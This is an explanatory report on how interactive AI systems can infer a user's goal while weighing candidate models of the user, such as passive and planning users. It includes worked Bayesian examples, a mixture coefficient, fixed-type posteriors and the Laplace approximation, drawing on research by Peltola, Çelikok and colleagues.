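# Learning during interaction which model of a human user is correct, and acting when none of them is

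## Why an AI system may need more than one model of its user

Many AI systems learn what a person wants from the person's responses, such as ratings, clicks, corrections or answers to questions. A response is evidence about a goal only under some assumption about how people with that goal respond. A *user model* is a precise form of that assumption, a rule that gives the probability of each possible response given the situation and the person's goal. A researcher can write the rule by hand as an equation, or a system can learn it in training. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), for instance, researchers trained assistants to predict a user's reply to a draft and revise the draft before the user sees it, though they have not yet tested the method with human users. Designers usually choose one user model and keep it, but they can also specify several, have the system adjust the weight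 on each as responses come in, and let its choices depend on those weights.

A small word-search game shows why one model may not be enough. In *Modelling User's Theory of AI's Mind in Interactive Intelligent Systems*, Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018) asked ten university researchers to help a computer program find a target word from a set of 20. The program showed a word and asked whether it was relevant to the target, the person typed "y" or "n", and the program chose another word. Each round lasted 15 questions. *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) likens the game to a simple version of Twenty Questions. Each person played every target word once with each of two versions of the program, and could earn an extra movie ticket for getting the program to the target quickly enough.

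*Designing AI that understands humans' goals better*, an Aalto University news item about the research, gives an example in which the target is "football" and every word so far has had to do with food. When a sport word comes up, the person will probably call it useful, because it is the first step in the right direction. If that word were "racket", which has little to do with football, someone who simply reports relevance would probably answer "no", while someone who thinks about the next question might well answer "yes", since a "no" could send the program back to food.

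These two people correspond to the two candidate user models in the game. A *passive user* reports how good the current item is and does not try to steer. A *planning user* chooses the answer that should bring better items next. In the simplest planning model, which looks one word ahead, the calculation depends only on the words likely to follow each answer, not on the relevance of the current word. The program uses the planning model to interpret answers from people who have some idea of how it will react. Peltola and colleagues do not suggest that people do this calculation in their heads.

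### One answer, two meanings

The program does not know the *goal parameter*, θ, which is the set of numbers that describe what the user wants. In the game, the researchers described each word by its similarity to the words in the set. The goal parameter was a list of weights on those similarities, which the program could use to estimate how relevant any word was. For a worked example, θ can simply be one of three targets, "tennis", "football" or "bread".

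Before the answer comes, the program has a *prior*, a probability for each value of θ. The *likelihood* is the probability that the user model gives to the response actually observed, worked out for each θ in turn. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The result is the *posterior*, the belief that takes the answer into account:

P(θ | answer) = P(answer | θ) × P(θ) / P(answer)

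The table applies the rule to a "yes" for "racket" after a run of food words. The likelihoods are invented, and each target has a prior of one third.

| Target | Likelihood of "yes", passive user | Posterior | Likelihood of "yes", planning user | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tennis | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| football | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| bread | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

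For the passive user, the three products are in the ratio 0.90 to 0.30 to 0.05. These add up to 1.25, so the probability of "tennis" is 0.90 divided by 1.25, or 0.72. A program that assumes a passive user now favours "tennis" over "football" by three to one, whereas a program that assumes a planning user has learned only that the target has to do with sport. If the person is planning and wants "football", the passive assumption makes the program favour the wrong word, even though the person gave a sensible answer.

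The system can also err by assuming that a passive user plans. Suppose a passive user wants "football" and truthfully answers "no" to "racket". With the same numbers, the passive model leaves the probability of "football" at 0.40, while the planning model cuts it to 0.05, because a planning user who wanted "football" would almost never have said "no" to a sport word. In simulations, Peltola and colleagues found this mismatch markedly harmful, so assuming that everyone plans is not a safe default.

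Early observations of a user can greatly change a program's beliefs about that user. *More Than Irrational* (2025) inferred a simulated user's hidden cognitive limit from its actions, and the first action alone moved the estimate far from a uniform prior, though that may depend on the design of the task. If the likelihood is wrong at that point, the program can become confident in a false conclusion very early.

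### People of both kinds

This would matter little if nearly all users were passive. The best evidence that many are not comes from *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), in which 750 people listened to songs on a custom-built music player. The researchers told half of them to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half only that their behaviour would help the researchers learn about people's music preferences. Each person then read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learns. The researchers controlled the actual recommendations to separate the effect of what people believed about the algorithm from the effect of what it played.

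People who had read that the algorithm mainly attends to "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who had read that it mainly attends to listening time. Expecting recommendations also changed behaviour on almost every measure, which Cen and colleagues say is a reason to doubt that participants were mainly trying to please the experimenters. Instructions that point people to particular buttons make steering easy to produce, so the 1.9 figure is a poor guide to the size of the effect on a real platform. But in a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants reported steering the services they use at home. Some ignore songs they enjoy because they fear getting too many like them. A sizeable group said they don't steer their algorithm and don't want to. A single user model for all 750 participants would therefore be wrong about many of them.

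Designers usually choose a single model of the user, most often a passive one. Katt and Kaski, in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), point out that systems that learn from people, including language models tuned on human feedback, generally treat the person as an oracle who supplies the true answer. They simulated users who shape their answers around what they think the system believes. When users judged the system's beliefs correctly, their answers led it to good options with far less waste than truthful answers did. When users misjudged those beliefs, performance got worse. These preliminary results suggest that the label "planning user" covers a range of behavior, because how people steer a system depends on how they think it works.

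### Putting the two models together

Peltola and colleagues handled the uncertainty by combining the two models with a *mixture coefficient*, α, a weight between 0 and 1 on the planning user. The combined model gives each answer the probability

α × (probability from the planning model) + (1 − α) × (probability from the passive model).

With α at 0.5, a person who wants "football" says "yes" to "racket" with probability 0.625, halfway between 0.30 and 0.95. The program starts with every value of α equally probable and updates its beliefs about α and θ together, since each depends on the other. If later answers make it clear that the target is "football", the program's estimate of α rises, because a planning user was about three times as likely as a passive one to say "yes" to "racket". While "tennis" is still possible, the same "yes" is weaker evidence of planning, since a passive user who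 wanted "tennis" would very likely have given it too.

The preprint's title refers to *theory of mind*, the human ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. Its central idea is that the system has a model of a user who has a model of the system. The same four researchers, Peltola, Çelikok, Daee and Kaski, reworked the preprint into *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (2019), which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In that paper, the person is a teacher and the system is a learner that chooses its own questions. The teacher can only respond to those questions and cannot design the whole lesson, so a teacher who gives answers that are not strictly true, such as the "yes" to "racket", can do better than one who always gives true ones.

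The names of the two models changed with the setting. What the preprint calls a passive user and an active user, the NeurIPS paper calls a naive teacher and a planning teacher. "Passive" is the safer word than "naive", because the planning user is also naive, in a different way. The planning user wants the program to succeed but assumes that it takes every answer at face value, and so does not expect it to allow for steering. Çelikok and colleagues place the two models on a four-level scale. Level 1 is a fixed description of the user, level 2 is a passive profile that the system learns, level 3 is a user who plans around a system that stays the same, and level 4 is a user who plans around a system that adapts. The word-search program mixes level 2 with level 4.

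The general theory behind the mixture is older. An agent that cannot observe the full state of the world can keep a probability for each possible state and revise it with every observation. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; journal version 2005) extended POMDPs to *interactive* POMDPs, in which the agent also keeps probabilities over models of the other agents. Some of these models are "intentional" and ascribe beliefs, preferences and rational choice to the other agent. Others are "subintentional", simple rules such as picking every action equally often. Models can contain models, so the nesting must stop at some level for the theory to be computable. A level-0 agent treats others as part of the environment, a level-1 agent models others as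 level-0 agents, and so on. In the supplement to their preprint, Peltola and colleagues describe the word-search program as a level-1 system with two models of the other agent, a level-0 planning user and a subintentional passive user, and the posterior of α as the program's belief over the two. That description is slightly loose, because the formula applies α afresh to every answer. An α of 0.7 is equally consistent with a person who steers in seven answers out of ten and with uncertainty about which kind of person is typing.

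Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi left for later research which prior to put on the models and how to meet the condition under which the models' probabilities converge. Roughly, the agent's prior must not rule out what the other agent actually does. Having only two hand-written user models gives little assurance that this condition holds.

### When neither model is right

Whatever the value of α, the mixture gives a person who wants "football" a probability between 0.30 and 0.95 of saying "yes" to "racket". No α can match a stricter person who wants "football" but considers rackets irrelevant and says "yes" with probability 0.05. This is an example of *misspecification*, which means that no candidate model, at any parameter setting, matches how the user really responds. Over a single question, the program can still fit this person's answers by inferring that they want "bread", because in the table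 a passive user who wants "bread" also says "yes" to "racket" with probability 0.05. The program would then mistake an unusual way of answering for a different goal.

Such people may not be rare. Participants in the survey by Cen and colleagues described browsing in incognito mode, keeping separate accounts for different moods, and obscuring their tastes so that the algorithm would not pigeonhole them. Someone who hides a preference fits neither model, because they are neither reporting it nor helping the system find it. A user who realizes that the program accounts for steering, and adjusts to that, also fits neither. Adding candidate models would cover some of these cases, but a designer cannot list every way a person might answer.

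Anyone who builds such a system needs to know how it can learn, from a limited number of responses, which model fits its user. They also need to know what happens to its confidence and to the goals it infers if none of the models fits.

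## Writing down the candidate user models

The invented likelihoods for "racket" covered one word and three targets. A working system needs a formula that covers any word and any θ.

For the passive user, *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* uses a formula from logistic regression. The system describes each item by a list of numbers, x, called its features. It multiplies each feature by the matching weight in θ and adds up the products. The total, written xᵀθ, is the item's score, and a standard S-shaped curve, σ, turns the score into a probability:

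P(yes | passive user, θ) = σ(xᵀθ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. In the paper's main simulations, a word's score was −4 plus 8 times its similarity to the target. A simulated passive user therefore said "yes" to the target with probability 0.98, to a word with a similarity of 0.5 with probability 0.5, and to a word with no similarity with probability 0.02. The formula does not include earlier answers, so the probability for a given word stays the same throughout a session.

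### A user who simulates the system

If Q(y) is the value to the user of giving answer y, the planning model is

P(y | planning user, θ) = e^(βQ(y)) / (e^(βQ(yes)) + e^(βQ(no)))

This rule is called a softmax. Q(y) is the total score of the items the user can expect to see after answering y, if they keep answering as well as possible. The *rationality parameter*, β, sets how reliably the user picks the better answer. When β is 0, the user is equally likely to pick either answer, and when β is large, they almost always pick the better one. Some randomness is useful because without it, a single mistaken answer would have probability zero under the user's real goal, and the system would rule that goal out permanently.

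The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores it multiplies. If "yes" scores 0.1 higher than "no", a user with a β of 20, the value used in the main simulations, says "yes" with probability 0.88. With a β of 5, the probability is 0.62.

The hard part is Q. To know what an answer is worth, the user must predict what the system will do with it, so the user model has to contain a copy of the system. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* sets this up as a Markov decision process, a standard description of problems in which each choice changes the situation for the next one. The situation is the history of questions and answers, the choices are the possible answers, and the copy determines which question comes next. For a user who looks one item ahead, the calculation for each answer goes like this:

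1. Add the answer to the history and update the copy's belief about θ, as if a passive user had given the answer.
2. Work out how likely the copy is to choose each item next. In the simulations the copy used *Thompson sampling*: it draws one θ at random from its posterior and picks the item that scores highest under that draw.
3. Average the scores of those items under the user's real θ, weighting each item by its probability of coming next.

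The nesting stops there because the copy uses the passive model.

The paper illustrates the result with ten items in a row and two peaks of relevance, one higher than the other. The system first asks about item 6, which lies between the peaks. A passive user says "yes" with probability 0.06. But a user who looks one item ahead does best to say "yes", because that makes the system more likely to ask about an item near the higher peak next.

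### Why the current item drops out

Let r be the score of the current item and V(y) the average score of the next item after answer y. With a one-step horizon, the value of an answer is Q(y) = r + V(y). Putting this into the softmax gives every term the same factor, e^(βr), which cancels:

P(yes | planning user, θ) = σ(β × [V(yes) − V(no)])

The system has already shown the current item, so an answer can't change its value. The item still matters indirectly because its features determine how an answer changes the copy's belief.

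The same paper uses a two-item example to show how much a system can gain from this model. The items have no features in common, and the system has to find the better one. A planning user who prefers item 1 says "yes" to item 1 and "no" to item 2, both to make item 1 more likely to come next. If the system assumes that the user always picks the better answer (an infinite β), a "yes" to item 1 is certain when item 1 is better and impossible when it is worse. One answer about either item therefore reveals which is better, though not by how much. A system that assumes a passive user has to ask about both items several times.

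Some invented numbers show the size of the difference. Suppose the system knows that a passive user would say "yes" to the better item with probability 0.6 and to the worse one with probability 0.4, but doesn't know which item is which. If it assumes a passive user, one "yes" to item 1 makes it 60% sure that item 1 is better. Each further answer multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5. To be 95% sure, the system needs eight more answers favouring one item than the other, which takes about 37 questions on average.

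Now suppose the system assumes a planning user with a β of 20. The copy would also be 60% sure after a "yes", so under Thompson sampling it would show item 1 next with probability 0.6, against 0.4 after a "no". The scores for 0.6 and 0.4 are 0.405 and −0.405. For someone who prefers item 1, "yes" is therefore worth 0.16 more than "no", and they would say "yes" with probability 0.96. One answer makes the system as sure as a lead of eight answers did under the passive model.

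With a β of 1, the same calculation leaves the system only 54% sure, less than the passive model's 60%. How quickly the system learns depends on how reliable it assumes the user is. If the person is passive, the first answer points to the wrong item 40% of the time, and a system that assumes an infinite β will then be certain of the wrong item after one question.

### Other kinds of user

The passive and planning models are two of many candidates. Çelikok and colleagues rank candidates on a four-level scale by how much the user adapts to the system, and so by how hard the user model is to learn during an interaction. Because the scale dates from 2019, placing later models on it requires judgement.

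| Level | How the model describes the user | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behaves in a way that the designer fixed in advance | A ready-made simulation of human cognition; a person who follows suggestions at a known rate |
| 2 | Reacts according to a profile that the system learns | The passive user; a person who follows suggestions at an unknown rate |
| 3 | Plans around a world or system that stays the same | A forgetful person in a maze; a driver who expects the car to cooperate from now on |
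| 4 | Plans around a system that learns from the user | The planning user; a person who overstates answers; a teacher who misjudges what a learner knows |

A level-1 model has little room for differences between individuals, but it can be a very detailed model of human cognition, so a higher level does not mean a more detailed picture of the person. Çelikok and colleagues think the right level depends on the application.

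One model near the bottom of the scale describes a user who either follows a suggestion or acts on habit. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) describe this user with a single number, the adherence level. Like α in the mixture of passive and planning users, it is a weight. It applies to the recommendation, and the remaining weight goes to the person's usual practice. They cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, so a model that assumed people obey would have been badly wrong there. If the designer knows the adherence level, this is a level-1 model. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) moves it to level 2 with an algorithm that learns the adherence level as the person responds.

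A user may also have reasons for refusing. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) models a person who can accept a machine's action or override it and incur a penalty. The person overrides only if the machine's action seems worse than their own best action by more than that penalty. One example is a passenger who wants to eat at a vegan restaurant but gives in to temptation whenever the car passes close to a doughnut shop. The passenger may accept a route that avoids the shop but is two steps longer, because saving two steps is not worth the trouble of taking over. To keep the nesting short, the paper assumes that the person expects the machine to agree with them from the next step onward.

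Level 4 includes users who exaggerate. Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020), in *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, showed 21 people a curve that was hidden from an optimisation program. The program asked for the height of the curve at one point after another and tried to find its peak. Most answers were far from the true height, and the participants got the program to high points faster than truthful answers did. Moderate exaggeration seemed to work best. Eighteen of the 21 had a background in computer science, technology or engineering, and all participants saw the program's current estimate on the screen. In a small pilot without that display, people were much less able to steer the program, so this candidate model suits well-informed users of a transparent system better than it suits the general public. One of the two participants who did worse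 than truthful answers reported answering randomly in some sessions to see how the program would behave. Neither the passive nor the planning model describes this behaviour.

Katt and Kaski, in *Theory of Mind in Human-in-the-Loop*, express this behaviour as a formula. Their modelled user wants the system to hold certain beliefs, such as the correct location of the peak. The probability of each answer is again a softmax, but an answer's value now depends on the belief it would produce in the system instead of the items it would bring up. When the true height would mislead the optimiser, the modelled user reports a greater one. The formula also needs the user's idea of what the system currently believes, and they list as an open question which of these ideas a designer should treat as probable.

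*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) builds its candidate models from known human biases. A person teaches a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as red cards in one and blue cards in the other. The learner keeps several models of the teacher, which differ in how strongly they assume the teacher relies on resemblance. A teacher with a strong bias keeps placing red and blue cards, because they look like the rule, and neglects the cards that would show that shape or number is irrelevant. The learner shifts probability towards the models that predict the teacher's actual choices. With simulated teachers, it eventually gave the correct model a probability of 0.99 when the teacher was biased and 0.9 when the teacher was not. In a study with 30 people, the learner's feedback led teachers to choose more informative cards, but the study does not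 show that the learner identified anyone's bias correctly, since nobody knew the participants' true biases.

### A user who forgets

The candidate in *More Than Irrational* makes mistakes because of poor memory. A simulated user walks through a T-shaped maze in which an object in a side room shows which arm of the T holds the reward. At every step, each memory of having seen the object has some probability, called the decay rate, of turning blank. At a rate of 0.4, a memory has an 8% chance of surviving five steps. The user works out where the reward probably is from the remaining memories, then acts sensibly on that belief.

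The researchers trained a separate policy, or rule for choosing moves, for each of 11 decay rates from 0 to 1. At 0, with perfect memory, the user looked at the object once and went straight to the correct arm. At 0.4, the user spent longer looking. At 0.7, the user sometimes forgot on the way and went back to check. At 1, the user guessed without visiting the room.

An observer who sees the moves but not the memories has to infer the decay rate and the contents of memory together. The researchers did this with a *nested particle filter*, which holds a set of possible decay rates and, for each rate, a set of imagined memories. After each move, the filter ages the imagined memories, works out the belief each would produce, and calculates how probable the actual move was under that belief. It then gives more weight to the rates that made the move more probable. Exact inference would have to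 cover every possible sequence of corrupted memories, and the number of sequences grows very quickly with the number of steps. By contrast, the computation needed for the filter's update grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

Averaged over all 11 rates, the error in the estimated rate was 90% lower after 45 steps than after the first step, and it was about 0.009 after 100 steps. The conditions were favourable, because the true rate was always one of the candidates, the filter had the right model of the maze and of how forgetting works, and the user's objective was known. The researchers acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents.

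They also gave the estimates to a simulated assistant that could stay silent, remind the user of what they had seen, or recommend a move, which carried a larger penalty. The assistant learned to leave users with decay rates up to 0.3 mostly alone and to remind moderately forgetful ones. For users with rates of 0.9 and above, it recommended moves, since they would forget a reminder almost at once. A model with a low β could also have predicted that these users would make mistakes, but the assistant could not have used it to tell whether a reminder would help.

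### Choosing the set

A designer can write down a few distinct candidates or a continuous family, such as all decay rates between 0 and 1. A family avoids an arbitrary choice of values but covers only one kind of variation. For example, no decay rate describes a person who remembers the object perfectly and deliberately takes the long way round. In practice, the two approaches can differ little. Although the decay rate is continuous in principle, the researchers used 11 values because each needed its own trained policy.

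The planning horizon is harder to settle. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* mostly uses a horizon of one step, on the grounds that people are unlikely to predict an interactive system far ahead. In its simulations, pairs of users and systems that planned three or four steps ahead did markedly better than pairs that planned one. Foresight in users is therefore desirable, but these simulations are not evidence that real users have it.

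*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) uses a theoretical model to show why the horizon matters. Suppose that tempting videos hold a user for ten minutes and the videos they value hold them for five. An algorithm that maximises viewing time will keep offering the tempting ones unless the user refuses more than half of them, and each refusal means giving up some immediate enjoyment. Shirali proves that steering the algorithm is worthwhile only for users who look beyond some critical horizon. Even a signal that takes little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can shorten that horizon considerably. The right user model therefore depends on the interface as well as the person. Under a passive model, a short-sighted user's viewing would be interpreted as a straightforward preference for the tempting videos.

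Longer horizons also take more computation. With 100 items and a horizon of four steps, an exact calculation must follow 100 million sequences of items for each possible first answer. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* reduces this to eight by replacing the possible next items with a single "virtual" item, their weighted average. The system must also repeat the user's planning for every θ it considers, but it can reuse much of the work. The copy's choice of items depends on the answers it receives, not on the user's real θ, so the system needs to compute the probabilities of those choices only once.

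Callaghan and colleagues save time by tracking only the nested beliefs and skipping the computationally demanding step of solving for the best plan. *Differentiable User Models* (Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski, 2022) replaces slow cognitive simulations with fast approximations, which made it possible to assist people in a menu-search task that had previously required hours of computation during the interaction.

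### Candidates that look alike

Adding more candidates is useful only if they assign different probabilities to the user's responses. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two candidates by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to the observed response. If those probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change, however many such responses arrive.

When two user models make nearly the same predictions, the system needs many observations to tell them apart. In the "racket" example, a passive user who wants "tennis" says "yes" with probability 0.90 and a planning user with probability 0.95. Even if the system knew the target and started with equal odds, it would need 56 "yes" answers in a row to make planning 20 times as probable as passivity. If the target is "football", where the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.95, three are enough. In one run of *More Than Irrational*,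 the true decay rate was 0.4, and the filter split its probability between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while because the two rates often led to the same moves.

Some candidate models assign exactly the same probability to every answer. In the one-step planning model, β and θ appear only multiplied together, so doubling every weight in θ and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. The system therefore cannot tell from any set of answers whether a person has strong preferences and plans carelessly or has mild preferences and plans carefully. The simulations avoided this problem by giving the system the correct β, which a designer would not know for a real person.

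A tie between candidates may not matter while the situation stays the same, because they make the same predictions, but it can matter a great deal when something changes. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that their adherence formula fits five accounts of how people decide whether to follow advice, from random lapses to adversarial choices. A doctor who ignores a recommendation out of distrust and one who ignores it because of something the patient said may have the same adherence level, but a clearer explanation from the system might change only the first doctor's mind. To separate such candidates, the system needs a situation in which they predict different responses, or information from outside the interaction.

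## Updating the belief about which model fits

Each response from a user is evidence about two things at once: what the user wants and how the user answers. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* updates both beliefs with the mixture of the two user models, which in symbols is

P(y | θ, α) = (1 − α) × P(y | passive user, θ) + α × P(y | planning user, θ)

The flat prior on α is called Beta(1,1), after a family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1. As responses y₁, y₂ and so on arrive, Bayes' rule produces a joint posterior, which has a probability for every combination of θ and α:

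P(θ, α | responses) ∝ P(θ) × P(α) × P(y₁ | θ, α) × P(y₂ | θ, α) × …

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the products still need rescaling.

The "racket" example shows why the system needs probabilities for combinations. With the same invented likelihoods and a flat prior on α, a single "yes" gives these results:

| Target | Probability of "yes", averaged over α | Posterior of the target | Mean of α if this is the target |
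|---|---|---|---|
| tennis | 0.925 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| football | 0.625 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| bread | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

Averaged over the three targets, the mean of α is 0.54. If the system later becomes certain that the target is "football", from evidence that has no other bearing on α, the mean rises to 0.59. A system that stored separate beliefs about the target and α would lose the connection between them and could not make this correction.

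### One candidate per response, or one throughout

The joint posterior contains one factor for each answer, and every factor is a mixture of the planning and passive models. The first answer can therefore come from the planning model and the second from the passive model, and α is the long-run share of answers that come from the planning model. A *fixed-type posterior* instead assumes that a single model produced all of the answers. To compute it, the system multiplies the probabilities that the planning model gave to each answer, does the same for the passive model, and compares the two products.

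These assumptions lead to very different numbers. Suppose the system knows the goal and asks a question to which a planning user says "yes" with probability 0.9 and a passive user with probability 0.3. Before the answer, the fixed-type system gives each type a probability of 0.5. After one "yes", the probability of a planning user is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. Each further "yes" to such a question multiplies the odds by 3. After ten "yes" answers, the odds are 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, and the probability is 0.99998.

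Under the mixture, the probability of a "yes" is 0.3 + 0.6α. The prior is flat, so after one "yes" the posterior density of α is proportional to that expression. Its average between 0 and 1 is 0.6, and dividing by 0.6 gives the density 0.5 + α. The mean is the integral of α(0.5 + α) from 0 to 1:

1/4 + 1/3 = 7/12 = 0.583

After ten "yes" answers, the density is proportional to (1 + 2α)¹⁰. It is easiest to work with u = 1 + 2α, which runs from 1 to 3. The mean of u is

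[(3¹² − 1) / 12] / [(3¹¹ − 1) / 11] = 2.75

and the mean of α is (2.75 − 1) / 2 = 0.875. In general, after n "yes" answers in a row, the mean is very close to 1 − 1.5/(n + 2). It takes 28 of them to reach 0.95. The fixed-type probability passes 0.95 after three.

Calculating 0.583 another way shows why the mixture updates so slowly. Given a flat prior and one "yes", the probability that the planning model produced the answer is 0.75. The posterior of α is Beta(2,1), with mean 2/3, if the planning model produced the answer, and Beta(1,2), with mean 1/3, if the passive model did. The weighted average is 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.583. Even if the system knew that the person had planned this answer, the mean would only rise to 2/3, because one planned answer is weak evidence about how many of the person's answers are planned.

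Real planning users would not say "yes" every time, so the next table shows what happens after ten such questions with different numbers of "yes" answers.

| Answers | Mean of α | Fixed-type probability of a planning user |
|---|---|---|
| 10 yes | 0.875 | 0.99998 |
| 9 yes, 1 no | 0.81 | 0.9996 |
| 6 yes, 4 no | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 3 yes, 7 no | 0.21 | 0.00003 |

Over ten questions, someone who plans every answer typically says "yes" nine times, and someone who never plans typically says "yes" three times. A mean of 0.81 after ten questions is roughly what someone who plans every answer produces, so a designer who concluded from it that the person plans about four answers in five would be misreading it.

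Six "yes" answers are typical of someone who plans half the time. If this person answers 100 questions and says "yes" to 60, the mean of α is still about 0.5, but its standard deviation has fallen from 0.29 under the flat prior to about 0.08, which is strong evidence that the person does some of each. Under the fixed-type model, the probability that the person is a planner has fallen to about 7 in a million, so that model makes it almost certain that the person is passive. That conclusion is an artefact of assuming that one candidate produced every answer.

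Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, gives a similar warning. In one example, a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of three circles, and each circle is a candidate rule for classifying points. A majority vote among the circles is always right. A posterior over the circles is based on the assumption that exactly one of them generated all the data, so as data accumulate, its weight concentrates on a single circle and its predictions become less accurate. This would happen even if the circles' error rates were 20% and 19.99%. Minka's remedy is to apply Bayes' rule to combinations of the candidates, as the mixture of user models does.

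The fixed-type posterior is still the better choice for people who answer in one way throughout a session. It needs only a handful of answers, while the mixture needs dozens, and a round of the word-search game has only 15 questions. Even 15 "yes" answers to questions as revealing as this one would raise the mean of α only to 0.91.

### Is the posterior of α a belief over models?

The posterior of α is more accurately described as a belief about how often each user model applies than as a belief over the two models. The latter description, which also appears in the supplement to *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, is right in one sense. If the mixture is correct, the mean of α is the probability that the planning model will produce the person's next answer, but not the probability that the person is a planning user. The fixed-type posterior is closer to the beliefs about other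 agents in an interactive POMDP.

The paper's results don't depend on this wording, because the program uses its beliefs about θ to choose words. The wording would matter to a designer who wanted to use α to sort users into types.

A mixture weight can carry the fixed-type probability if the designer sets up the mixture differently. O'Neill and Kypraios (2014), in *Bayesian model choice via mixture distributions*, treat the whole dataset as one observation from the mixture, so that all of it comes from one model or all of it from the other. They do this to compute the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability that one model gives to all the data divided by the probability that the other gives. With a flat prior, the mean m of the weight converts exactly:

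Bayes factor = (3m − 1) / (2 − 3m)

After one "yes" the two kinds of mixture are identical, and the formula correctly converts a mean of 0.583 into a Bayes factor of 3. They differ from the second answer on. In the mixture that O'Neill and Kypraios use, the mean stays between 1/3 and 2/3 however strong the evidence, and after ten "yes" answers it is 0.66666. Putting 0.875 into the formula by mistake would give a negative Bayes factor, which is meaningless. Readers therefore can't interpret a reported value of α unless they know which kind of mixture produced it.

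### Computing the posterior

In the paper's main simulations, θ was a list of 11 weights, and no exact formula exists for the joint posterior. The researchers used a *Laplace approximation*, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, in four steps:

1. Replace α with its logit, ln(α / (1 − α)), which can take any value from minus infinity to infinity.
2. Find the combination of θ and logit with the highest posterior density.
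3. Measure how sharply the logarithm of the density curves downwards at that peak.
4. Use the normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature.

The first step matters because the result depends on the scale. After ten "yes" answers in the example, the density of α rises all the way to 1, so it has no peak to fit a bell curve around until α is converted to the logit scale. *Choice of Basis for Laplace Approximation* (MacKay, 1998) shows that, for models whose parameters are probabilities, a transformed scale can give better results than the original one. For two candidates, this transformed scale amounts to the logit.

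Using the logit scale doesn't remove the problem near 0 and 1. For the same ten answers, the Laplace approximation peaks at α = 0.88 and has a mean of about 0.84, while the exact mean is 0.875. The error is much larger near 1, where the approximation gives a 0.8% probability that α is above 0.99 and the exact probability is 7%. The logit scale stretches the values of α just below 1 into a long tail, and a bell curve falls much faster there than the true density.

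More data would not necessarily fix this. The posterior usually approaches a bell curve around the true value, but *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models* (Bochkina and Green, 2014) shows that this fails when the true value lies at the edge of the parameter's range. In some directions the posterior then approaches a bell curve cut off at the edge, and in others a Gamma distribution, which is lopsided. For someone who answers exactly as the planning model predicts, the posterior of α should approach a bell curve cut off at 1. The simulated users in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* were all fully passive or fully planning, so the true α was always at an edge, where the approximation is weakest. The mixture still did about as well in those simulations as a system with the correct single model, which suggests that errors in α did little harm to what the system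 learned about θ.

A Laplace approximation can also miss a good explanation when two combinations of θ and α fit the person's answers well, such as "the person wants tennis and is passive" and "the person wants football and is planning." The joint posterior then has two peaks, and the approximation describes only one. A designer can check for a second peak by starting the search from several points.

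### A mixture weight as a test between models

In *Bayesian hypothesis testing as a mixture estimation model*, Kamary, Mengersen and colleagues (2014) propose comparing models in general by the posterior of a mixture weight instead of the posterior probability of each model, which this report calls the fixed-type posterior. They object that the posterior probability depends directly on the prior probability of each model, which people rarely have good grounds for choosing. It also requires the average probability that each model gives to the data over all its parameter values, which is hard to compute. And it generally rules out improper priors, such as "every number is equally likely", which do not add up to 1 but which statisticians often use to express ignorance.

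Kamary and colleagues' alternative treats each observation as if the mixture had produced it separately, and estimates what proportion of the data supports each model. This proportion is the model's weight. The result is a distribution over the weights, so it includes a measure of uncertainty. Standard methods for fitting mixtures can compute it, and improper priors become acceptable if the models share parameters with the same meaning, as the passive and planning models do with θ. Kamary and colleagues write that an estimate of the weight "cannot be viewed as a proxy" for a model's posterior probability, and they don't consider that probability worthwhile for testing. In their view, the gap between 0.875 and 0.99998 doesn't mean either number is wrong, because the two measure different things.

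Robert (2022), in *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses*, argues that the mixture contains both of the original models, at α = 0 and α = 1, and that the posterior will move to one end if the model at that end is right. With plenty of data, this is a good answer to the objection that the mixture is a third model that nobody believes in. In a session of 15 questions, however, the posterior may have hardly started to move.

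#### How fast the weight converges

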